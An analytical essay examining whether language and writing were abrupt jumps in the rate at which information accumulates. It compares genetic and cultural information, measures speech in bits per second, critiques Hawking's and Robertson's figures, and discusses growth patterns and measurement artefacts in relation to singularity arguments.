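# Language and Writing as Jumps in the Rate of Information Transfer, and What They Imply About a Future Singularity

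## The claim that language and writing were jumps in information transfer

Several writers on evolution and technology treat the history of life as a history of information. For billions of years, they argue, genes were almost the only way one generation passed information to the next. Then animals began to learn from one another, and people began to talk and, much later, to write. Each new means made information accumulate much faster. Some expect machine intelligence to bring another such increase, and a few connect it with the idea of a technological singularity. The claim draws on evolutionary biology, archaeology and computing, and several of its terms need exact definitions before anyone can test it.

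### Bits and channels

*Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996) defines a bit, the standard unit of information, as the answer to a yes-or-no question. One answer separates two possibilities, two separate four, and *n* separate 2ⁿ, so twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one item from about a million. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. Identifying the letter at one position takes two questions, so each position can hold at most two bits. Bits measure the number of possibilities regardless of their value, so a page of random typing holds more bits than a page of Darwin.

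A channel is any means by which information passes from one individual or generation to another, such as genes, imitation, speech or writing. A gene is a molecule and a spoken sentence is a disturbance of the air, so they may not carry information in the same sense. The biologists Jablonka and Lamb (2006), in *The evolution of information in the major transitions*, offer a test that applies to every channel. Information passes by heredity when the receiver rebuilds the sender's state, exactly or nearly, and a difference in the sender leads to a similar difference in the receiver.

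Genes pass the test, because a mutation in a parent's DNA turns up in some of the offspring. Imitation also passes, because young birds that hear an adult sing an altered song can grow up singing it, with no change in their DNA. Speech adds information that a listener could not have copied by watching, such as where the herd was yesterday or which plant killed someone. Writing can convey such information to readers the writer never meets.

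Channels also differ in who can send information and when. A child gets genes only from two parents, at conception, but can learn a technique from anyone nearby at almost any age and teach it to a friend the same day. Jablonka and Lamb trace this freedom to the nervous system, which let animals respond to what others did without touching them or receiving any material from them.

How much information a channel can carry depends on how many different messages it allows. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) calls heredity "limited" when there are far fewer possible types than individuals, and "unlimited" when the possible types vastly outnumber all the individuals that have ever lived. If birds could pass on only ten songs, specifying one would take fewer than four bits. A stretch of DNA 100 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Szathmáry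 classes both DNA and human language as unlimited.

### What a technological singularity is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technical change was accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

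Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism for the idea. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

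The modern use of "singularity" owes most to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and put the likely date between 2005 and 2030. Besides computers, Vinge considered networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human mind. Vinge thought von Neumann had probably used the word to mean ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity because it would make existing models of the future useless. In this sense, a technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which machine intelligence makes technical change far faster than people can follow.

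The best analogy Vinge could find came from evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every variant in the real world. People can test variants in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests at much higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. This already outlines an argument from past speed-ups to a future one, but it concerns only how fast minds find solutions. The emphasis on how information is passed on came from biology.

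### From major transitions to tipping points

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry attributed the great increase in some lineages' complexity since life began to eight events, which Jablonka and Lamb restate. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, the forerunners of cells. Independent genes joined into chromosomes. DNA took over storing information and proteins took over the chemical work, both of which RNA had done before. Simple cells gave rise to cells with a nucleus, asexual clones to sexual populations, and single cells to plants, animals and fungi with many kinds of cell. Some solitary animals formed colonies with non-breeding castes. Last, primate societies became human societies with language.

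The transitions on the list are varied, but each changed how living things store, transmit or interpret information. Sex, for example, means getting one's information from two parents instead of one. Maynard Smith used that example in an interview for Web of Stories, and described the transitions as "a revolution or a series of revolutions" that depart from the usual picture of gradual change. The list names changes of kind, however, and gives no rates. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (Partridge, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on organising computer data, states explicitly that each transition also made evolution faster, and credits the idea to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry.

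Most of the eight events also bound units that had once reproduced on their own into a larger whole, but language and the switch to DNA and proteins did not. Jablonka and Lamb put these two in a separate category, in which an existing kind of individual gains a new type of information and the means to pass it on. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) reports that other biologists fault the list for lacking theoretical unity, with language as the example. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) likewise separates changes in information from changes that also create a new unit of selection, then asks whether humans are now entering a further transition. Szathmáry concedes that a human group is not like a beehive, but keeps language on the list, partly because it is such a powerful new system of inheritance.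 On this view, language's unlimited range allowed culture to keep building on itself without an obvious end.

The 1995 list ends with language. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (Bentley and O'Brien, 2012) starts with language and covers what came after. Bentley and O'Brien, both anthropologists, open with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and ask whether such forecasters are crackpots or have noticed something that social scientists miss. They answer with a history of three tipping points, a term they take from climate science for a threshold past which a small disturbance permanently changes a system.

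Language is the earliest of the three. It let people store information in one another's minds, so a larger group could hold more of it. Its date is uncertain because speech leaves no fossils, but statistical studies of how languages have diverged suggest that it is roughly 100,000 to 200,000 years old.

Next, people began to store information outside the brain. Bentley and O'Brien see the clearest early sign of this in the burst of cave art, ornament and ritual in Europe around 45,000 years ago. They also treat writing as external storage. It began in Mesopotamia in the fourth millennium BC, mainly as bookkeeping. Mass media and the Internet are later forms of the same kind of storage.

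The last tipping point is the arrival of machines that can accumulate and manipulate vast amounts of information by themselves. Until then, stored knowledge could lead to something new only after a person had read it, and one person can read only so much. Such machines remove that limit. Bentley and O'Brien cite computers that test scientific hypotheses against data, and they describe a dispute over whether machines could ever produce a revolution in science or only fill in the details of existing theories.

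### Where the lists disagree

Set side by side, the accounts agree on language and on little else.

| Account | Nervous system | Language | Writing | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry (1995) | Not listed | Last transition | Not listed | Not listed |
| Jablonka and Lamb | Added as a transition | Last transition | Not listed | Not listed |
| Szathmáry | Open question | Last transition | Not listed | Not listed |
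| Hawking | Not listed | One stage, shared with writing | Same stage as language | Possible part of a later "self design" phase |
| Bentley and O’Brien | Not listed | A tipping point | Shares a tipping point with cave art and the Internet | A tipping point, once machines process information themselves |
| Partridge and colleagues | Included, following Jablonka and Lamb | A transition | A transition | The latest transition |

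Some of the differences come from where an author looked. Jablonka and Lamb admit that they had overlooked the nervous system in earlier work, because its signals travel within one animal and they had been studying what passes between animals. Other differences come from how finely an author divides the steps. *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* (2019) counts seven original transitions where Jablonka and Lamb count eight, and adds photosynthesis, gene regulation, neurons and the changes in nerve connections that make memory possible.

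The disagreement about writing matters more because it changes the number of past cases. Partridge and colleagues treat writing and printing as separate transitions, writing for its effect on the structure of information and printing for its effect on the economics. Hawking treats "language, and particularly written language" as a single critical stage, comparable in importance to DNA. Bentley and O'Brien see writing as a late form of outside storage, which began on cave walls, but they are inconsistent about where language ends and outside storage begins. In their conclusion, they call the ability to use information outside one's own brain perhaps the most significant tipping point and count other people's heads as outside storage, though they had earlier credited storage in other people's heads to language. Depending on the account, human history before computers therefore contains one,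 two or three such changes.

### The argument in six steps

None of these authors sets out the whole argument from past jumps to a future one. Put together from their parts, it runs as follows:

1. Genes accumulate information slowly.
2. Language abruptly raised the rate at which human populations gain and keep new information.
3. Writing abruptly raised that rate again.
4. The cause each time was a new channel.
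5. AI is a new channel of the same kind.
6. So people should expect another abrupt rise.

Steps 1 to 3 concern the past, and each could be true without the others. All three need a rate defined the same way for genes and culture. Hawking offered one, by which books add useful information at least millions of times faster than DNA does. The figures that Bentley and O'Brien cite measure other things. One is a judgement that language made cultural processes more potent "by orders of magnitude". The other is an estimate that, because of writing, the world now holds perhaps a billion times as much specialised knowledge as there was technological variation in a prehistoric band of hunter-gatherers. "Abruptly" also needs a timescale, since a change that took ten thousand years is sudden compared with the history of life but very slow compared with a human lifetime.

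Step 4 is a causal claim drawn from a sequence of events, and the same literature offers a rival explanation. Bentley and O'Brien attribute the burst of art 45,000 years ago to denser local populations, in which more people lived close enough together to invent things, improve them and pass them on before the knowledge died out. If density was the main cause, a new channel might have much less effect in a population of the same size.

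Whether AI belongs with speech and writing, as in step 5, depends on which features of AI count. Speech and writing move thoughts from one person to another, whereas Bentley and O'Brien's third tipping point is about machines that produce new knowledge outside human minds. Partridge and colleagues leave open whether computers are best seen as a form of life or as an extension of people, but they count a new transition either way.

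These researchers differ in how far they would accept step 6. Partridge and colleagues think history is likely to repeat itself, though they expect the recurring pattern to be human habits and technology changing together. Bentley and O'Brien take Kurzweil seriously but write that nothing in the archaeological record would have let anyone at any point predict what came next. Szathmáry defends the theory of major transitions as an explanation of the past, with only limited power to predict.

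Step 6 also describes something less than a singularity. The rate of information transfer could rise abruptly and then settle at a new level that people could, with some effort, keep up with. Vinge's future would require something like Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. Speech and writing are not precedents for such a loop, because neither designed its own successor.

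## Four different things called the rate of information transfer

Hawking's figures and Bentley and O'Brien's figures measure different things, so anyone asking whether "the rate" jumped needs to distinguish four measures.

Take a village where an elder recites the same long epic every night. The *transmission rate* is the number of bits that pass from the elder to the listeners per second or per year, whether or not the listeners have heard them before. The *stock* is the number of bits the village holds at a given moment, in its people's genomes, their memories and any records, counting each distinct item once. The *accumulation rate* is the number of new bits the village gains and keeps per year, after subtracting what it loses:

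accumulation rate = (stock at the end − stock at the start) ÷ years between

The *rate of trait change* is how fast a measurable feature changes. For the length of the villagers' spear points, it could be measured in millimetres per century.

Each of these can change without the others. If the elder recites twice a night, transmission doubles and the stock stays the same. If each generation adds ten lines to the epic for a thousand years, the stock grows large even though the accumulation rate never rises. Spear points can keep changing, lengthening for one century and shortening the next, without anyone learning anything new about making them. The measures can even move in opposite directions. If someone writes the epic down and the nightly recitals stop, transmission falls, but the village forgets fewer lines and so may accumulate more over the years.

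### How fast people speak and listen

Counting yes-or-no questions, as Hawking does, assumes that all the possible answers are equally likely. Real messages are more predictable: after "elephan" nobody needs the "t". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, dealt with this by means of entropy, an average that weights each possible symbol by its probability *p*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

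In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) applied this to speech in 17 European and Asian languages. They had 170 native speakers read aloud up to 15 short texts, which translators had matched for meaning. The speakers practised first, and the researchers cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds. They divided the number of syllables in the dictionary pronunciation by the time taken, so "probably" counted as three syllables even if a speaker swallowed one. They also used large collections of written text to work out how unpredictable a syllable is in each language, in bits, given the syllable before it in the same word. Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gave bits per second.

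The languages differed widely in both information per syllable and speaking speed. A syllable carries 4.8 bits on average in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese. Guessing the next syllable is like choosing among 32 possibilities at 5 bits and among 256 at 8 bits, according to the French research centre CNRS in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. But people speak more slowly in languages that carry more information per syllable, so the two differences largely cancel out. The average rate was about 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

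That figure is probably too high, because Coupé and colleagues counted context only within words. A word's first syllable therefore counts as new information even when the previous words make it obvious. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) point out this redundancy and get a lower number for English from Shannon's estimate that each letter carries only about one bit when the reader knows the preceding text. At five letters a word and 160 words a minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture, that makes 13 bits a second. The estimates differ by a factor of three because of how much context they take into account.

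Thirteen bits a second is close to the rate of about 10 that Zheng and Meister find for human behaviour in general, based on measurements from most of the past century. An expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute strikes ten keys a second, at one bit each. A memory champion who memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits a second. A shuffled pack of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the record holder memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that you can think of 10 bits a second as the number of binary decisions a person can make in that time.

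Their method needs a task, because without one the answer depends on how finely an observer measures. A twitching toe yields more bits in microns than in centimetres. Once the task is to type a text, only the choice of key matters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) spells out what this leaves out: striking the same key slightly harder, or blinking between two keystrokes, does not change the text and adds nothing to the rate. Formally, Zheng and Meister take the entropy of a person's actions and subtract the part that the task does not explain:

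I = H(A) − H(A|C)

A stands for the actions and C for the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. The second term is zero for a manuscript typed without errors.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). Those processes hardly matter for language and writing, because people don't use the muscle adjustments of walking to pass on stories or recipes.

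Writing is not a much faster channel than speech between two people. Zheng and Meister put reading English at 28 to 45 bits a second and listening at 13, so a practised reader takes in words roughly two to three times as fast as a listener. Writers gain no speed over speakers, since even an expert typist falls a little short of a lecturer. Writing can still raise the total for a population, because one text can reach thousands of readers. Speech itself may never have sped up. Coupé and colleagues suggest that its rate reflects a limit of the human brain that has probably been in place for a long time. They measured only living languages, so that is an inference, but if it is right, the rate of transmission by speech has stayed roughly the same since people first spoke as they do now.

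### Genes carry a great deal, nearly all of it old

Genes are often described as the slow channel. Compare them with a parent who talks to a child for an hour a day. At 39 bits a second, a year of this comes to

39 × 3,600 × 365 ≈ 5 × 10⁷ bits

and at 13 bits a second to a third of that. A single copy of the human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ positions at up to two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. So one copy can hold as much as the parent would get through in more than a hundred years of daily talks, and a child receives two copies at conception, one from each parent. Spread over a generation of 25 years, one copy works out at nearly 8 bits a second, day and night, which is close to the rate at which people think and type.

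Zheng and Meister use the 6 × 10⁹ figure as an upper bound on what genes could contribute to the brain's wiring. They call it a "vast overestimate" because most possible sequences would not produce a working brain. Hawking puts the useful content at about 10⁸ bits, which still equals two years of the daily talks.

Genes have a high transmission rate but a very low accumulation rate. Almost every bit a child receives was already in its parents and everyone else, since people differ at only a tiny fraction of positions in their DNA. Billions of bits pass to each child, but on Hawking's estimate the useful information in human DNA changes by about one bit a year, or 25 bits in a generation.

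### Hawking's comparison of genes and books

Hawking derives that one bit a year, and the corresponding figure for books, from a few estimates. Much of the human genome is repetitive or inactive, so its three billion letters hold perhaps 10⁸ bits of useful information. A paperback novel might hold two million bits, so the useful information in the genome would fill 50 novels. A major national library has about five million books, or 10¹³ bits.

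Hawking assumes that useful human DNA has changed by a few million bits in the several million years since people's ancestors were apes. He gives no source for this figure, though the geneticist Motoo Kimura had derived a rate from the theory of natural selection in 1961. About 50,000 new books appear in English each year, and at two million bits each they contain 10¹¹ bits.

| | Human genes | Books |
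|---|---|---|
| Stock | 10⁸ useful bits | 10¹³ bits of text |
| Change per year | About 1 bit | 10¹¹ bits |
| Change per year as a share of the stock | 1 part in 100 million | 1 part in 100 |

The ratio of the yearly changes is a hundred billion. Hawking does not state the last row, but it follows from his figures. The ratio there is only a million, because the library starts with a far larger stock. The smaller ratio is the one to use for comparing how fast the stocks double.

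The figures in the two columns are also counted differently. For genes, Hawking excludes repetitive and inactive DNA, which cuts the raw 6 × 10⁹ bits by a factor of 60. The change per year includes only what remained after natural selection had removed most of the failures. For books, he counts everything. If a novel has 80,000 words of five letters, his two million bits works out to five bits a letter, about what it would take if all the letters were equally likely. At Shannon's one bit a letter, the same novel holds 400,000 bits. Hawking also doesn't subtract what books have in common, though a national library holds many editions of the same novel and many textbooks that teach the same algebra. And the genetic figure is for one genome, while the book figure is for a whole collection, which Hawking estimates would take about 15,000 years to read at a book a day.

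When one DNA letter replaces another that was just as useful in its time, the information in the genome changes but does not increase. Hawking's one bit a year measures the rate of change, so it may overstate the net gain.

Hawking says that "the great majority of this information is garbage", and his final ratio, of millions or even billions, allows for this. The lecture gives no figure for the discount, but it can be calculated. Reducing 10¹¹ to a million means counting only one bit in 100,000 as useful, and reducing it to a billion means counting one in a hundred. The year's 50,000 new books would then add between half a book and 500 books of useful information. Hawking gives no reason for choosing either end of this range.

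The broad conclusion still holds despite all this. Modern books would accumulate useful information no faster than genes only if a whole year of English publishing contained a single bit worth keeping, and no plausible correction for redundancy or worthless material would reduce the total that much. But the comparison is between an average over millions of years and one year in the late twentieth century, after book production had been growing for centuries. Hawking gives no figure for people who could talk but not write, or for the early centuries of writing. So the calculation supports a large gap between genes and modern publishing, but it doesn't show how much of that gap came from language, writing, printing or a larger population, or whether any part of it opened suddenly.

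### Robertson's levels of civilization

In *The New Renaissance* (1998), Douglas Robertson, a geologist at the University of Colorado, ranked civilizations by their most advanced way of handling information and assigned each level a quantity in bits. Saint-Andre's *The New Renaissance?* (2004) and Munafo's *Stages of Civilization* both reproduce the figures. Neither gives a derivation, and Saint-Andre calls them rough estimates.

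| Level | Bits | Increase over the level before | Approximate start, as Saint-Andre dates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No language | 10⁷ | | |
| 1. Language | 10⁹ | 100 times | 100,000 years ago |
| 2. Writing | 10¹¹ | 100 times | 6,000 years ago |
| 3. Printing | 10¹⁷ | 1 million times | 1450s |
| 4. Computers | 10²⁵ | 100 million times | Recent decades |

It is unclear what these numbers measure. Saint-Andre ties the lowest level to DNA, in which case 10⁷ is a tenth of Hawking's estimate for useful genes. Munafo defines the same level by the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, which suggests memory instead. The billion bits for language would fit in one person's memory. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who lived a hundred years and never slept could take in at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. The 10¹⁷ bits for printing must describe a whole society, and they cannot be a count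 of different books, because English-language publishers would need a million years to write that much at Hawking's rate of 10¹¹ bits a year. The figure might include every copy of every book, or be an upper limit on what presses could produce.

Saint-Andre describes the figures as the "carrying capacity" of each method. Capacity differs from stock, since an empty notebook has the same capacity as a full one. If the levels are capacities, they limit how much people could have kept but don't show how much people did keep.

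The figures also don't include a rate. One could calculate a rate by assuming that people filled each level's capacity by the time the next level began. Spoken language would then have added 10⁹ bits in about 94,000 years, or about 10,000 bits a year, and writing 10¹¹ bits in about 5,500 years, or about 20 million bits a year. The capacity rises a hundredfold between the two, but the rate rises nearly two-thousandfold because writing's total is divided by a shorter period. Moving the start of language back to 200,000 years ago would double the apparent jump without changing any of the figures for writing.

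Taken at face value, the figures also weaken the idea that language and writing were two great leaps, because those two steps are the smallest on the scale. Printing and computers account for nearly all of the growth, partly because Robertson seems to have counted raw data at the top. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The New Renaissance*, Robertson says that a modern particle accelerator experiment produces as much data in five minutes as the whole Library of Alexandria held. This comparison has the same fault as Hawking's, in a stronger form, because it counts whatever hits a detector the same way as scrolls that someone thought worth writing and storing.

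### Why the argument depends on accumulation

The first three steps of the argument, on genes, language and writing, make the most sense as claims about accumulation. If they were about transmission, the claim that genes are slow would be false, and the gain from writing would be only a factor of two or three for any one reader. If they were about stock, they would establish too little, because a stock grows as long as gains exceed losses, so a huge library could result from a sudden rise in the rate or from steady work over a very long time. Trait change is a poor substitute, since a mutation worth a bit or two can transform a body, while a thousand new plant names leave a village's tools unchanged.

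Accumulation is the hardest of the four to measure. A psychologist can time speech in an afternoon, and an archaeologist can measure spear points with calipers. To measure accumulation, a researcher has to compare information with everything the population already held to see what was new, and also has to know what lasted. Knowledge that people never wrote down and later forgot has mostly left no trace, so the evidence is thinnest for the period in which language arose.

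The rate also depends on which information we count. For genes, natural selection supplies a rough standard of usefulness, because harmful variants tend to disappear. Culture has no equivalent that everyone accepts. People can keep a false theory of disease for a thousand years and let a correct one go out of print. Counting everything people keep therefore gives a different rate from counting only what is true or useful. In Hawking's case, choosing what share to count as useful changes the answer by a factor of a thousand.

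Even with an agreed standard, accumulation is hard to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain totals. On Hawking's numbers, a million years of human evolution alters about one per cent of the useful information in the genome. To detect that change by subtraction, a biologist would need to know both the earlier and the later total to well within one per cent, but Hawking gives the present total only as "something like a hundred million bits".

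## What would count as a jump

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument depend on a jump, meaning a lasting rise in a rate, completed in a time that is short by a stated standard. A stock of information can grow very steeply without any sudden event, so even a perfect record of how much people knew in each century would not be enough to show whether language or writing caused a jump.

### Four patterns of growth

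Let *x* be the stock and *t* the time in years. The accumulation rate, dx/dt, is how much the stock changes per year. The growth rate is that change as a share of the stock.

| Pattern | Simplest formula | Time the stock takes to double |
|---|---|---|
| Step in level | x = x₀ before date T, x₀ + A after it | No regular doubling |
| Step in growth rate | dx/dt = r₁x before date T, r₂x after it, with r₂ larger | Shortens once, at T |
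| Exponential growth | dx/dt = rx | Always the same |
| Hyperbolic growth | dx/dt = kx² | Halves with every doubling |

For this argument, a jump is a sudden increase in how fast knowledge grows, not a one-off gain in how much is known. If refugees bring fifty new recipes to a village, the village knows more from then on, but it invents recipes no faster than before.

Steady exponential growth is easy to mistake for a jump. By Hawking's figures, a national library grows by 1 per cent a year. At that pace, both its collection and the number of books it adds each year would double every 70 years. After 700 years it would be adding about a thousand times as many books a year as at the start, with no abrupt change at any point. People now produce more new information per year than ever before, but this is not evidence of a jump, because it would be true in every year of steady exponential growth.

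In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises in proportion to the stock. This could happen if people made new ideas by combining pairs of old ones, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly as the square of the number of ideas. The solution of the equation is

x = x₀ ÷ (1 − kx₀t)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. That is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. No real stock can become infinite, so the formula has to stop describing the world some time before that date.

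With few measurements, a hyperbolic curve can look like a series of jumps. Someone who knew the stock only in years 0, 1,000 and 1,500 would see it double in a thousand years and then again in five hundred. Nothing happened in year 1,000 to speed up growth, but they would naturally look for a cause. Language and writing could be two points on a smooth curve of this kind.

### Punctuated equilibrium and tipping points

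Two established ideas about sudden change are similar to the idea of a jump but mean something different. The first is from *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), in which the palaeontologists Eldredge and Gould argued that a new species usually arises quickly, in a small, isolated population at the edge of its parent species' range, and then changes little for as long as it lasts. They rejected the view that whole populations turn slowly and evenly into new species. On their account, many of the breaks between fossil species would be real, rather than gaps left by missing fossils.

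In punctuated equilibrium, an animal's traits change faster during a burst, which leaves it with a new shape, and then the rate of change falls back. If language had given people a great deal of new knowledge and accumulation had then returned to its old pace, that would have been a punctuation and not a jump.

Bursts of this kind seem to be common in culture as well as in biology. In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) built family trees with a model that allowed both gradual change and sudden change where branches split. They found evidence of bursts in a group of enzymes, in squid and their relatives, and in the Indo-European languages. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of the Kra-Dai languages and their speakers' looms, reports bursts in the looms but treats basic vocabulary as changing gradually.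 The two papers therefore differ on whether vocabulary changes in bursts, at least for these language families. Neither result bears directly on accumulation, because a language gains nothing when one word replaces another.

The other idea is the tipping point, which for Bentley and O'Brien is a threshold that can't be uncrossed. The effects may come long after the crossing, and whether they look like a break in a curve depends on the chart's scale, so a tipping point can lead to slow change. Unlike a tipping point, a jump can in principle reverse, for instance if a society collapses and loses its schools.

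The variable that crosses the threshold may also differ from the one that jumps. In a Santa Fe Institute working paper, Lamberson and Page call this a "contextual" tip. Their example is a country where human rights slowly get worse until an uprising becomes possible. Bentley and O'Brien's account of the art of 45,000 years ago could be another example, with population density as the variable that rises gradually.

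The long delay makes claims about tipping points hard to test. Börner and Dijkstra (2026) warn in *To tip or not to tip*, a climate science paper, that a sudden change in a series of measurements generally does not show where the threshold was. The claim that language was a tipping point 150,000 years ago is compatible both with a burst of art 100,000 years later and with the absence of any burst at the time. A jump is easier to check because it has to appear in the rate itself.

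### Abrupt by what standard?

Suppose a transition takes 5,000 years. If the stock had been doubling every 230,000 years, the transition lasts about 2 per cent of one doubling time and would look like a single moment on a chart of the whole period. If the stock doubles every 900 years afterwards, it doubles more than five times in 5,000 years, growing nearly fiftyfold. A transition from the slower pace to the faster one would therefore be abrupt compared with the growth before it and very gradual compared with the growth after it.

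Börner and Dijkstra describe the same difficulty with ice sheets. The present loss of ice is fast for glaciers, which normally change over many thousands of years, but slow compared with the warming that drives it. They doubt that the public sees the loss as abrupt.

Stephen Jay Gould later proposed a numerical standard for fossils, which Gingerich (2001) quotes in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*. A change counts as punctuated if it takes up "1 percent or less of later existence in stasis". A species that lasted five million years after forming would have had to form within 50,000 years. The standard works poorly for the history of communication because it is stricter for recent events, which have had less time to last. Language, at 100,000 to 200,000 years old, would have had to emerge within 1,000 to 2,000 years, writing within about 55 years, and printing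 within about six.

For this argument, it is better to compare a transition's length with the doubling time before it and with a human generation. The first comparison shows whether a new channel broke with earlier growth. The second shows whether people could have kept up, which matters because a technological singularity is by definition too fast for people to follow. A 5,000-year transition spans 200 generations of 25 years each, so it could be a real jump and still be a poor precedent for a singularity.

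### The interval effect

Measured rates of change also depend on how far apart the measurements are. Gingerich, a palaeontologist, pointed out in 1983 that evolution appears faster when it is measured over shorter periods. To see why, Gingerich later simulated three populations in which some trait, such as body size, changes by 0.1 standard deviations every generation. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals differ from one another.) In a *trend*, every change goes the same way. In a *random walk*, the direction of each change is random. In a *zigzag*, the population keeps reversing direction and stays close to where it started.

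A researcher calculates a rate by dividing the difference between the first and last measurements by the time between them. In the trend, 100 generations add up to 10 standard deviations, so the measured rate is 0.1 standard deviations per generation, which is correct. In the random walk, many of the steps cancel out, so the typical distance from the start after *n* steps is only √n steps. That is 10 steps, or one standard deviation, after 100 generations, and 100 steps, or ten standard deviations, after 10,000. The measured rates are therefore 0.01 and 0.001.

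| Measured over | Trend | Random walk | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 generation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 generations | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 generations | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

Likewise, a random walk measured over 100 years seems to move ten times as fast as one measured over 10,000, although the process is the same. Evolution in real animals often looks more like the zigzag. The field studies and fossils in Gingerich's survey both came very close to that pattern, and *Three modes of evolution* (2024) reports that changes in fossil series are as large over a hundred years as over a hundred thousand.

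Measurement error alone can produce the effect. Suppose an archaeologist's measurements of two spear points are off by a total of one millimetre. If the points are ten years apart, the error adds a tenth of a millimetre a year to the rate. If they are a thousand years apart, it adds a thousandth of a millimetre a year. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, tested how much of the effect this could explain. They split each published rate into an amount of change and a length of time, shuffled the amounts at random and recalculated the rates, so that a change that had taken a million years might now be paired with a single decade. In their largest dataset, 5,886 records of body size, a curve fitted to the real rates explained 86.9 per cent of the variation, while curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6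 per cent on average. The real data differed clearly from the shuffled data only over the longest periods, where true change was large enough to outweigh the errors.

De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, found the pattern even in changes within a single generation, where evolution was impossible. Most of these changes were in harvested fish. Across six datasets, they attributed 99.5 per cent of the differences in how steeply rates fell to the spread of time periods in each dataset. Without the body-size data, that figure drops to 39 per cent.

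This matters for the history of information because researchers usually know recent events in finer detail than old ones. The rate of a random walk that has never sped up will seem to triple, and then triple again, if an archaeologist can measure it only every 10,000 years in the distant past, every 1,000 years in the middle period and every 100 years recently. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) found the same effect in artefacts.

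Measurement noise can even imitate hyperbolic growth. O'Meara and Beaulieu call their fitted curve "hyperbolic" because the measured rate is a constant divided by the measurement interval, which describes a flaw in measurement and not the growth of a stock. But if the interval is always a tenth of an event's age, the measured rate is also a constant divided by the number of years before the present. In true hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the curve becomes infinite. The two formulas have the same form, so a series of noisy measurements could seem to point to a singularity at about the present day.

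Losses determine how much the effect distorts a rate of accumulation. A stock that only grows behaves like the trend, so its rate comes out right over any period, apart from errors. A stock in which gains and losses nearly cancel behaves more like the random walk or the zigzag. This affects Hawking's comparison of genes and books, because nobody can know within a year which new books will last. Four million years of genetic change is 160,000 human generations, so the rate of useful genetic change over one generation would be 400 times the long-run average if it were a random walk, and 160,000 times if it were a zigzag. Even the larger correction is smaller than Hawking's lowest ratio, a million, so the gap between genes and modern books would shrink but not close.

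The simplest remedy is to use equal intervals. O'Meara and Beaulieu cite a study of bird extinctions that averaged them over moving 100-year windows and, contrary to expectation, did not find the highest rate in the present. De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting the amount of change against time instead of dividing change by time.

### When slow change looks sudden

Coarse dating has the opposite fault, because it can make a gradual change look sudden. If one layer of a cave contains only plain stone tools and the next, 8,000 years younger, contains beads and carvings, the change could have taken ten years or nearly all of the 8,000. With nothing in between, the beads seem to appear all at once. Dating errors can have the same effect. If each date could be wrong by 2,000 years either way, objects that people developed over 3,000 years may all appear to be the same age.

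Fossil hunters have long known about such gaps, and some have used them to explain too much. Eldredge and Gould cite a 1970 study of fossil snails that attributed an apparent leap in form to a period when no sediment settled, without any evidence from the rocks to favor that explanation over the alternative. If missing rock can explain every break, no sequence of fossils could count against gradual change. It is also a mistake to treat every break as a sudden change, because a gap in the record sets only an upper limit on how long the change took.

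Bentley and O'Brien themselves ask whether a form that seems to emerge rapidly may be the product of many small changes over a long time. They describe the European burst of 45,000 years ago as the outcome of slow changes in stone tools over hundreds of thousands of years. They also point out that the burst is easy to see because cave paintings, ornaments and tools of antler and stone survive well. People who had earlier kept records on wood or skin would probably have left no trace of them.

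### Five questions for each case

Anyone who claims that a new channel caused a jump should be able to answer these questions:

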